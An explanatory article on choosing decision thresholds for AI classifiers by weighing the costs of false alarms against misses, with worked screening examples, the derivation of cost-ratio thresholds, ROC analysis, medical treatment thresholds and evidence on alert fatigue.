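# Setting error tolerances for AI by the costs of each kind of mistake

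## Two kinds of mistake, and why accuracy hides the difference

An AI system that sorts cases into two groups can make two kinds of mistake. It can act on a case that did not call for action, which is a false alarm (false positive), or pass over a case that did, which is a miss (false negative). The two rarely do the same harm. When a cancer screening program misses a tumor, the patient may lose the best window for treatment, while a false alarm brings anxiety and further tests. For a spam filter, the false alarm is worse. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out in *Imbalanced classification* that sending a legitimate email to the spam folder does much more harm than letting a piece of spam through.

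An error tolerance is the rate of each kind of mistake that the people responsible for a system accept. Evidence is almost never good enough to bring both rates to zero, so anyone who uses a system has accepted some rate of each, whether or not they thought about it. The methods for choosing those rates deliberately come mostly from medical decision-making, cost-sensitive classification (a branch of machine learning) and safety engineering, and they share a small vocabulary.

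### The terms, on one example

In an invented example, a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 200 of them have. The prevalence, or share of people who have the disease, is 2%. An AI system reads each person's scan and produces a score, which is higher when disease looks more likely. To turn scores into decisions, the clinic picks a decision threshold, and the system flags only the people who score at or above it.

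Setting A uses a low threshold. The system flags 180 of the 200 sick people and misses 20, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. It raises false alarms for 980 of the 9,800 healthy people and does not flag the other 8,820, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is also 90%. Setting B uses the same system with a higher threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 98%. Each such pair of sensitivity and specificity is an operating point.

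| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 180 | 140 | 0 |
| Sick people missed | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 | 0 |
| Healthy people left alone | 8,820 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.4% | 98.0% |

A person who has just been flagged wants to know the chance that the flag is right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is 180 out of 1,160, or about 16%, under setting A and 140 out of 336, or about 42%, under setting B. The figure for setting A is low because healthy people outnumber sick people 49 to 1 here, so the 10% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of sick people who are correctly flagged. Many people find this figure hard to believe because they expect a test with 90% sensitivity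 and 90% specificity to be right nine times out of ten.

Positive predictive value therefore depends heavily on prevalence. If the clinic ran setting A on a group where 2,000 of 10,000 people were sick, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find 1,800 of the sick people and raise 800 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 69%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) covers a wider range. With sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, the positive predictive value falls from 88.9% when the condition is present in half of all cases to 0.8% when it is present in one in a thousand.

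Many systems give their score as a probability, so calibration matters too. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, of the people it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. A system can do well on other measures and still be poorly calibrated. Baygin and colleagues took 5,000 simulated cases with known true risks and made the predicted probabilities either too moderate or too extreme, without changing their order. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% stayed at 76.9% because no prediction crossed that threshold. But by their formula, a person whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 25% in the moderate version and about 1% in the extreme one. A clinic that used the extreme predictions with a lower threshold of 10% would miss everyone whose true risk was between 10% and 25%.

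Calibration isn't enough either. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the example of a forecast that assigns the same probability to every case. A 2% forecast for all 10,000 people in the screening program would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in deciding whom to examine.

### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold from setting A to setting B spares 784 healthy people a false alarm but misses 40 more sick people. Moving the threshold can't lower both counts at once.

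*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye, to show why reducing one kind of mistake can increase the other. Suppose healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. If the test flags every eye above 30, it flags some healthy eyes and misses some diseased ones. Lowering the threshold catches more of the diseased eyes but also flags more of the healthy ones, because the two groups overlap.

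Their illustration for mammography quantifies the tradeoff. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they act at 2%, those figures might be 95 and 50. The rates rise by 15 and 30 percentage points, but they apply to groups of very different sizes. In a population like the one in the running example, with 200 sick and 9,800 healthy people, the lower threshold would find 30 more cancers and raise 2,940 more false alarms, or 98 for each extra cancer. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, which the scores don't measure.

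A better model, or better data for it to work on, can improve the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms by making the scores of sick and healthy people overlap less. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening seems to be an example. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on nearly 106,000 women, half of whom had their mammograms read with AI support and half by the standard method of two radiologists. The AI sorted the scans into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and it also helped the readers spot cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, whereas lowering the threshold alone would have raised sensitivity only by adding false alarms.

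The trial's main outcome, the rate of cancers discovered between screening rounds, was less clear-cut. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, in-situ ones. The improvement in the trade-off is probably real, but the trial doesn't establish that it led to fewer cancers appearing between screenings.

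### Why the useless rule scores best

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right, and it is the first measure people use. In the running example, it is 90.0% for setting A and 97.4% for setting B. A rule that flags nobody, which needs no AI or scan, has the highest accuracy of the three at 98.0%, even though it misses every sick person.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity in which prevalence sets the weights:

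accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 2%, sensitivity gets 2% of the weight in accuracy and specificity gets 98%, so a system could lose all of its sensitivity and keep the same accuracy by gaining a couple of points of specificity. Replacing setting B with the empty rule, which flags nobody, misses 140 more sick people but avoids 196 false alarms, so accuracy goes up. Accuracy rises whenever a change removes more than one false alarm per extra miss, however severe the disease is.

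In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts and reported that more than 95% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the full count. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 called for a tornado; 28 of those were right and 72 were false alarms. Another 23 tornadoes arrived without a warning, so 96.6% of the forecasts were correct overall. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Yet that rule would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley had forecast. In 1887, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended the program because he believed that predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. He may have been wrong, but his reason concerned the costs of mistakes,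 which the percentage of correct forecasts doesn't measure.

Analysts still make the same mistake. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, the statistician Frank Harrell mentions an extensive analysis that reached 97% accuracy on data where always predicting the event would have reached 98%. He also shows that the problem can occur when neither outcome is rare. He simulated 400 people, 57% of whom had the outcome, and made the true risk depend on age and sex. The most accurate model ignored sex, so someone choosing between models by accuracy would have discarded useful information.

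Using accuracy in any of these cases assumes that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, because accuracy subtracts the same amount for each. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that ranking systems by accuracy is the same as ranking them by the total harm of their mistakes when both kinds are equally harmful. They give two examples of what this implies, and few people would accept either if asked directly. In criminal sentencing, it makes wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, it makes a missed case, which may end in death, exactly as bad as a false alarm, which may end in treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

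Researchers still routinely report accuracy. Flores and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning in general; FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, on health. Among papers with a two-way classifier, about 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% did, while 78.8% used AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Net benefit, which unlike accuracy weighs the two kinds of mistake by their harm, appeared in fewer than 25% of these papers at each conference.

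These percentages are approximate because a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the papers, a stronger model reviewed those with two-way classifiers, and people checked only a handful. A paper that reports accuracy may also report better measures. AUC-ROC, the measure health researchers favor, doesn't solve the problem because it describes how well a system ranks cases, without any threshold or costs. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues defend it as a measure of ranking but add that no value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

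### Two ways to set a tolerance

Since accuracy doesn't favor setting A or setting B, the choice needs another basis. One approach is for the people responsible to decide how many false alarms do as much harm as one miss. This number is called the cost ratio, r. A short formula converts r into a threshold, which then determines the error rates. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, without picking a sensitivity in advance. Using that threshold amounts to accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed.

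The alternative is to set a maximum rate for one kind of mistake and then make the other as rare as possible. "We must find at least 90% of cancers" is one such rule. This approach is appealing, according to Feng and colleagues, because it is "sometimes difficult or immoral to assign the values of costs" to the two errors, and in most applications experts can't readily supply them. With a maximum rate, a hospital or regulator can proceed without agreeing on how many false alarms are as bad as one death.

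Van Calster and colleagues grant that requiring 90% sensitivity sounds reasonable, but they are not persuaded, because the risk threshold that achieves it depends on the accompanying specificity and prevalence and could be almost anything. The rule might mean acting on a 10% risk of cancer in one hospital and a 1% risk in another, although a missed cancer is no worse in the second.

In a simulation, Baygin and colleagues compared five rules for setting a threshold on the same scores. The prevalence was 10%, and they counted each miss as 20 false alarms. The rule meant to minimize the weighted total of errors reached a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 86.7%. The rule that required at least 95% sensitivity reached 95% and 80.7%. Per 1,000 cases, their totals were equivalent to 279.5 and 274.0 false alarms. The second rule had the lowest total of the five. It did slightly better than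 the first because they had chosen both thresholds on one set of data and tested them on another.

But that ranking depends on treating a miss as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss were only 5 times as harmful, the error counts at the same thresholds would give a total harm of 199 for the 95% rule and between 143 and 160 for the other four, so the 95% rule would go from least harmful to most harmful. Someone minimizing total harm would then raise the threshold, while someone bound to 95% sensitivity would have to leave it where it was. People can set a fixed maximum without debating how bad each mistake is, but the number they choose still commits them to a judgment about it.

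## From the costs of each mistake to a threshold

The clinic can turn the harms of the two mistakes into a threshold by comparing, for each person, the expected cost of flagging them with the expected cost of leaving them alone. The person is either sick or healthy, and the clinic either flags them or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a cost in whatever unit the clinic prefers, such as money, days of illness or years of life.

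Only the differences between these costs affect the decision. The cost of a false alarm, C_FA, is the difference in cost between flagging a healthy person and leaving them alone, which here is a follow-up examination and some worry. The cost of a miss, C_miss, is the difference in cost between leaving a sick person alone and flagging them. It is smaller than the full harm of the disease, because a sick person who is flagged still has to go through treatment and may die anyway.

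### Deriving the formula

Suppose a person has probability p of being sick. If the clinic flags them, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it leaves them alone, it misses a sick person with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. At low values of p, flagging costs more. At high values, leaving the person alone costs more. The threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two are equal:

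p* × C_miss = (1 − p*) × C_FA

Moving every term with p* to the left gives p* × (C_FA + C_miss) = C_FA, and therefore

p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss) = 1 / (1 + r)

The last step divides the numerator and denominator by C_FA, where r is the cost ratio C_miss / C_FA. The clinic should flag anyone whose probability of disease is at or above p*.

For example, if r is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 100 people who each have a 5% risk, flagging everyone produces about 95 false alarms. Flagging no one produces about 5 misses, which are equally bad in total because each miss is as bad as 19 false alarms (5 × 19 = 95).

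| Cost ratio r | Threshold p* | Of 100 people exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 sick, 50 healthy |
| 4 | 20% | 20 sick, 80 healthy |
| 9 | 10% | 10 sick, 90 healthy |
| 19 | 5% | 5 sick, 95 healthy |
| 99 | 1% | 1 sick, 99 healthy |

The top row is the threshold that many systems use by default.

A 10% threshold is lenient. Like the surgeons' threshold for ovarian tumors, it accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case. It is easy to read the table backwards and think that 10% allows only one false alarm for every nine or ten sick people found. A clinic that would accept only one false alarm per nine sick people found has an r of 1/9 and needs a threshold of 90%.

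A smaller mistake is to take r from a different cost table without adjusting it. Ångström's 1922 model of weather warnings, which Flores and colleagues adopt, assumes that taking precautions costs C whether or not the storm comes, and that failing to take them before a storm costs L. The best threshold is then C/L. If the storm damage is 20 times the cost of the precautions, the threshold is 5%, but r is 19, not 20. Someone who correctly takes precautions still pays for them, so a miss costs only L − C more than taking them. The difference hardly matters at high ratios, but when the damage is only twice the cost of the precautions, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, whereas putting r = 2 into the formula would give 33%.

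### Setting A or setting B

With one false alarm as the unit of harm, setting A in the screening example costs 20r + 980, for its 20 misses and 980 false alarms. Setting B costs 60r + 196. Setting A is better when

20r + 980 < 60r + 196

which simplifies to 40r > 784, or r > 19.6. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, setting A costs 1,160 and setting B costs 736. If it is as bad as 49, they cost 1,960 and 3,136.

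The threshold formula gives the same answer. Setting A flags 824 people whom setting B does not, and 40 of them (4.85%) are sick. Putting r = 19.6 into 1 / (1 + r) also gives 4.85%. The settings differ only in whether they flag these 824 people, and the clinic should flag them as a group only if their 4.85% risk is above its threshold.

At r = 10, setting B has a lower total than setting A, 796 against 1,180, even though setting A averages only about 5.4 false alarms for each sick person found (980 false alarms for 180 people). The average is misleading because setting B would also find most of those 180 people. Setting A finds 40 more, with 19.6 additional false alarms for each.

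If the system's scores are calibrated probabilities, the clinic can set its own threshold instead of picking one of these settings. At r = 19, it would flag everyone with a risk of 5% or more, which probably includes some of the 824 people but not others. Comparing totals is more useful when a vendor offers only a few fixed settings, or when the scores aren't probabilities.

### The same choice on the ROC curve

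Engineers and radiologists often make this choice on a graph. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible threshold. Setting B is the point with a false alarm rate of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 0.70, and setting A is the point at 0.10 and 0.90. The slope of the line between them is

(0.90 − 0.70) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 2.5

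So for every additional percentage point of healthy people the clinic flags, it finds another 2.5 percentage points of the sick. One point of the healthy is 98 people and 2.5 points of the sick is 5 people, so flagging more people is worthwhile if 5 misses are worse than 98 false alarms, which again means an r above 19.6.

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the general condition. Two points on the graph have the same expected cost when the slope between them equals

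(C_FA × share of healthy people) / (C_miss × share of sick people)

With 49 healthy people for each sick one, the required slope is 49/r, so a slope of 2.5 gives r = 19.6. In their own example, negative cases outnumber positive ones five to one. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the required slope is 5, and the best point is on the steep lower-left part of the curve, where the system flags few cases. If a miss is 25 times as costly, the slope drops to 1/5, and the best point is far up the curve, where the system flags many.

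Their method also helps when people disagree about r. The convex hull is a line stretched tightly over the top of all the points that the available systems can reach. A system whose points all lie beneath that line is never the least costly, whatever the prevalence and the cost of each mistake. A hospital can therefore discard such systems before agreeing on how bad a miss is.

On a smooth curve, the best threshold is where the tangent has the required slope. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows why this agrees with the probability formula. The slope at any cutoff equals the likelihood ratio there, or how many times more common that score is among sick people than among healthy ones. Before the scan, the odds that a person in the screening program is sick are 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the scan, which should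 be 1 to r at the threshold, so the likelihood ratio there has to be 49/r. Exactly one cutoff meets this condition if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score.

Prevalence appears in the slope but not in 1 / (1 + r) because that formula applies to a person's probability after the scan, which already takes prevalence into account. The cutoff on a raw score has to move when prevalence does. *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, an appendix to a National Academies report, works through an example of a disease for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false alarm costs 0.05 years, so r is 10 and the probability threshold is about 9%. At a prevalence of 10%, the required slope is 0.90, and the best point on the appendix's curve has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 17%. At a prevalence of 1%, with the same harms, the slope is 9.9, and the best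 point has a sensitivity of 42% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors had a version of the formula long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. Their example was a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen who might need an operation for appendicitis, as Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

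*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algebra. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). This is the same formula as before, with B as the cost of a miss and H as the cost of a false alarm.

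The resulting thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it isn't very probable, but want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. The threshold can also vary within one disease. Boyles and colleagues cite a study of adults with HIV and suspected tuberculous meningitis, in which clinicians' treatment thresholds ranged from 51.4% for a very stable patient to 0% for a very unstable one.

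In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, testing first, which produces two thresholds. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result can change what the doctor does.

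The screening system can serve as the test. Suppose the clinic acts when the risk of disease is 5% or higher, and the scan itself is free and harmless. Under setting A, a flag multiplies a person's odds of disease by 9 (0.90 / 0.10), and no flag divides them by 9. Someone whose risk before the scan is below about 0.6% will stay under 5% even if flagged, and someone who starts above about 32% will stay over 5% even if not flagged. The scan can change the decision only for people between those figures, and the range is narrower if the scan carries risks of its own.

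Boyles and colleagues apply the upper threshold to tuberculous meningitis, which kills nearly everyone who isn't treated. They take a treatment threshold of 2% and a test whose negative result divides the odds of disease by 10. The upper threshold then works out to about 17%, though they read 20% off a chart. A patient with a 40% risk before the test still has a risk of about 6% after a negative result, so withholding treatment because of that result would be a mistake. The test may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as to learn whether the infection resists a particular drug.

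According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those they apply in practice. Doctors may be weighing harms that the calculation left out, or they may be inconsistent.

### Cost tables that go wrong

The formula gives a usable threshold only if both mistakes cost something. Elkan (2001) sets out the formula for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and requires that, in the cost table, a wrong label always cost more than the right one.

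If a hospital counts only its own spending and someone else pays for follow-up examinations, it may enter the cost of a false alarm as zero. The threshold then falls to 0%, and the policy with the lowest calculated cost is to flag everybody. If finding the disease early does nothing for the patient, the cost of a miss is zero or less, and the lowest-cost policy is to flag nobody. In both cases, one action is at least as good as the other whether or not the patient is sick, so no score could change the decision. This is sometimes correct, as with a disease that has no treatment, but perhaps more often it means that somebody has left a harm out of the table.

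Elkan also found an inconsistency in a table that came with a widely known set of German credit data. The table assigns these costs to a bank's decisions:

| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so Elkan argues that both entries in the top row should be equal. The 1 is profit the bank didn't make and the 5 is money it lost, so they are measured from different baselines. With one applicant from each cell of the table, the bank loses 5 on one loan and gains 1 on another, ending 4 down. With four borrowers who all repay, it ends 4 ahead, a difference of 8. The table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

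This error doesn't change the threshold. Compared with refusing, granting a loan still gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 5 if they default, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/6, or about 17%. But the error does make the totals wrong, which matters if the bank compares branches or years with different mixes of applicants. Counting the lost profit twice, as a cost of refusing and again as a gain from granting, would do more damage. The cost of a false alarm would double to 2, the threshold would rise to 2/7, or about 29%, and the bank would lend to people it should refuse. Elkan advises measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from the bank's position before the decision, which makes both errors harder to make.

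### Moving the threshold or reweighting the data

Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so their yes-or-no answers correspond to a threshold of 50%. A developer who needs a threshold of 5% can train the model as usual and then lower the threshold, or change the training data so that the model's 50% threshold falls where the 5% threshold should be.

Elkan proves how large that change has to be. To make a target threshold p* line up with a model's existing threshold p0, multiply the number of negative examples, or the weight of each, by

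[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0) / p0]

When p0 is 50%, the second factor is 1 and the first is 1/r. For a 5% threshold, each healthy person in the training data should count as 1/19 of a person. The clinic's 9,800 healthy people would then count as about 516, compared with 200 sick people.

Elkan proves this but recommends against relying on it. Changing the balance of the data has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, so it is simpler to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold afterward. However, pruning, which simplifies a decision tree after training, can reduce it to a rule that never predicts the rare class, so Elkan prefers to leave trees unpruned when they are used to estimate probabilities.

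Later experiments mostly support moving the threshold. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared moving the threshold, resampling the data and changing the costs on one problem. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, meaning they offered the same trade-offs between misses and false alarms. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), which covers 45 tasks, treats threshold tuning as already known to be useful in general. It cites, among other evidence, a test on 138 drug-discovery datasets in which most classifiers benefited, and a 2024 comparison in which adjusting the threshold worked more consistently than weighting the classes or adding synthetic examples of the rare class.

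Moving the threshold is also easier to undo than building the costs into training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that MetaCost, a method that relabels the training data according to the costs, requires retraining the model whenever those costs change. With a separate threshold, a clinic that revises r from 19 to 9 only has to raise the threshold from 5% to 10%.

Reweighting also changes what the scores mean. After the adjustment for r = 19, a person whose real risk is 5% gets a score of 50%. If someone later applies the 5% threshold to those scores, they adjust twice for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The system will then flag people whose real risk is as low as about 0.3%, as if a miss were as bad as 361 false alarms.

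Still, building the costs into training sometimes helps. Flores and colleagues trained models to predict breast cancer risk. The suggested risk thresholds for preventive treatment range from 1.66% to 3%, and they modified one model to use a 2% threshold during training. Over the whole range of thresholds, it did worse than the ordinary version, with a log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of 0.193 against 0.155. Within the range doctors would use, it did better, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. The result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that training with the threshold in mind is worth trying when the threshold is known and unlikely to change much.

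Whichever route developers take, they should choose and test a threshold on cases that the model hasn't trained on. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library with a tool for tuning thresholds, explicitly warns about this. A model's scores separate the two groups better on its training cases than on new ones, so a threshold that looks best on the training cases may be wrong in use.

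### What the formula assumes

The formula gives a probability, so poorly calibrated scores put the cutoff at the wrong level of risk. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) compared a decision tree with a naive Bayes model, a type that tends to give overly extreme probabilities, over a full range of costs. The decision tree had the lower average loss (0.231 against 0.328) when they set the threshold directly from the costs. The naive Bayes model had the lower average loss (0.188 against 0.248) when they instead used the costs to set the share of cases flagged, so that only the ranking of scores mattered.

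**Independent decisions.** Flagging one person must not affect what happens to another. This condition fails when capacity is limited, as with beds in an intensive care unit. If the screening clinic can examine only 336 people, it can't run setting A even when r is 50, and it does best by examining the 336 at highest risk. The cutoff then depends on capacity, and r matters only for deciding whether to pay for more capacity.

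**Constant costs.** Every miss must do the same harm, and so must every false alarm. Elkan's counterexample is credit card fraud. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. The formula still works if the bank applies it to each purchase separately. The bank should refuse a $10 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 40%. The threshold is about 15% for a $100 purchase and just under 4% for a $1,000 purchase. A single threshold for all purchases would block too many small ones and let through too many large ones.

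Costs can also depend on the probability itself, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this leads to double counting. They consider a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. Suppose blood thinners prevent 80% of second clots but cause serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a clot without it exceeds 2% / 0.8, or 2.5%. But a doctor might instead calculate the benefit for a typical patient with a 30% risk of a clot, put that benefit into the 1975 formula and get a threshold of 8.3%. Comparing a patient's own clot risk with that figure counts the risk twice, once in the benefit and once in the probability. Patients with a risk between 2.5% and 8.3% would then go without a treatment that would help them. Anyone setting a threshold for a model that predicts future events, rather than one that detects a disease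 already present, can make the same mistake.

Patients also differ in what they value. Under Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot has a threshold of 5% instead of 2.5%. If a screening program uses one r for everybody, that average may fit few of the people it screens. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, suggest that people accept this kind of calculation more readily for decisions about populations than about individuals.

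## Listing the harms and agreeing on a cost ratio

The threshold formula requires a cost ratio, which nobody can calculate from the data. The people responsible have to list the consequences of each kind of mistake and then judge how the two lists compare.

### Making the list

Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from how people respond to it, so the list should begin with the action that a flag triggers. In the screening clinic, that action is a follow-up examination. If a flag led straight to surgery instead, each of the 980 false alarms under setting A would do far more harm, and r would be lower.

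The list also needs to include what would happen without the system. Some people the system misses would notice symptoms and see a doctor in time anyway, and others would gain nothing from an earlier diagnosis. For example, trials of existing ovarian cancer screening methods have found no gain in survival, so a woman whose cancer one of those tests misses may lose little compared with a woman whose cancer it finds. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) cites five-year survival rates of 93% for women diagnosed at the first stage and 13% for those diagnosed at the last, but that gap may overstate the harm of a missed case.

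Whoever makes the list should then trace each mistake through to its final consequences, which can come much later. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that, in UK data, 2.3% of women with a false alarm went on to have a lumpectomy (removal of part of the breast), or 76 of every 100,000 women screened in one round. Only 64% of the women with a false alarm had the all-clear after six months, and the last of them waited two years.

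The emotional harm is harder to measure. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had had a false alarm and 152 whose mammograms had been clear. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the first group and 13% of the second were anxious about breast cancer. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most looked back on it as one of many minor strains, and 98% said they would attend again. *The WISDOM Study*, however, reports a 37% drop in later attendance after a false alarm. The findings may differ because women don't always do what they intend, or because the studies cover different countries and decades. It's worth checking local attendance, because a woman who stays away may later have a cancer that nobody finds, and that miss is part of the harm of the false alarm.

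Correct flags can do harm too. Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so the patient gets treatment they didn't need. It lowers the average benefit of finding a case, and therefore the average harm of missing one.

Finally, the list should record who bears each harm and whether anyone can undo it. For the screening clinic, it might look like this:

| | False alarm | Miss |
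|---|---|---|
| What happens next | A follow-up examination | No examination, and false reassurance |
| What would happen without the system | No examination | Some people would develop symptoms and see a doctor in time |
| Worst plausible end | A serious complication from an invasive test | Death from a disease that was still treatable |
| Who bears it | The healthy person, and patients waiting for the same staff | The sick person and their family |
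| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, within months | Sometimes, if the next screening catches the disease |

Each entry can then be given a number. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns illustrative costs for the ovarian tumor model that surgeons often use with a 10% threshold: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy patient alone. A miss therefore costs 80 more than a detection, so r is 80/5 = 16 and the threshold is about 6%.

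### When false alarms pile up

This arithmetic treats the thousandth false alarm as no worse than the first. That is doubtful when the same staff respond to all of them, because people who see many false alarms may stop responding to the true ones. Hospitals call this alert fatigue, and most of the evidence for it comes from software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies.

Doctors override most medication alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that they overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts in one emergency department. At two large academic medical centers, the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

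High override rates don't prove that doctors are missing important warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined medical records and judged only 7.3% of alerts clinically appropriate, so doctors were right to ignore most of them. But about 6% of alerts got an inappropriate response, and those alerts were almost twice as likely to be appropriate as not. That is roughly what one would expect if doctors had got into the habit of dismissing warnings.

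*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) gives the best estimate of the size of the effect. It covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

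The study compared clinicians with one another rather than changing the number of alerts, so other differences between them might explain some of the result. Responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which is evidence against one popular account of alert fatigue, that people gradually stop responding to a familiar warning. Other research is split. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a study in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

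Even a modest effect could reverse the clinic's choice. Setting A produces 1,160 flags and setting B produces 336. Suppose staff follow up every flag under setting B but, because there are so many more under setting A, only a random 75% of those. Setting A, though more sensitive, would then lead to treatment for 135 sick people, compared with 140 under setting B. The two settings would lead to treatment for the same number if staff followed up about 78% of setting A's flags.

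AI systems can produce many false alarms. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services looked for bleeding in emergency brain scans and raised false alarms on 12.65% of the scans without bleeding. Radiologists who could see the AI's results raised them on 0.17%.

In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They modeled the effect of AI support and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. That is about 1 to 10 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared, and it looks like a good trade for critical illness.

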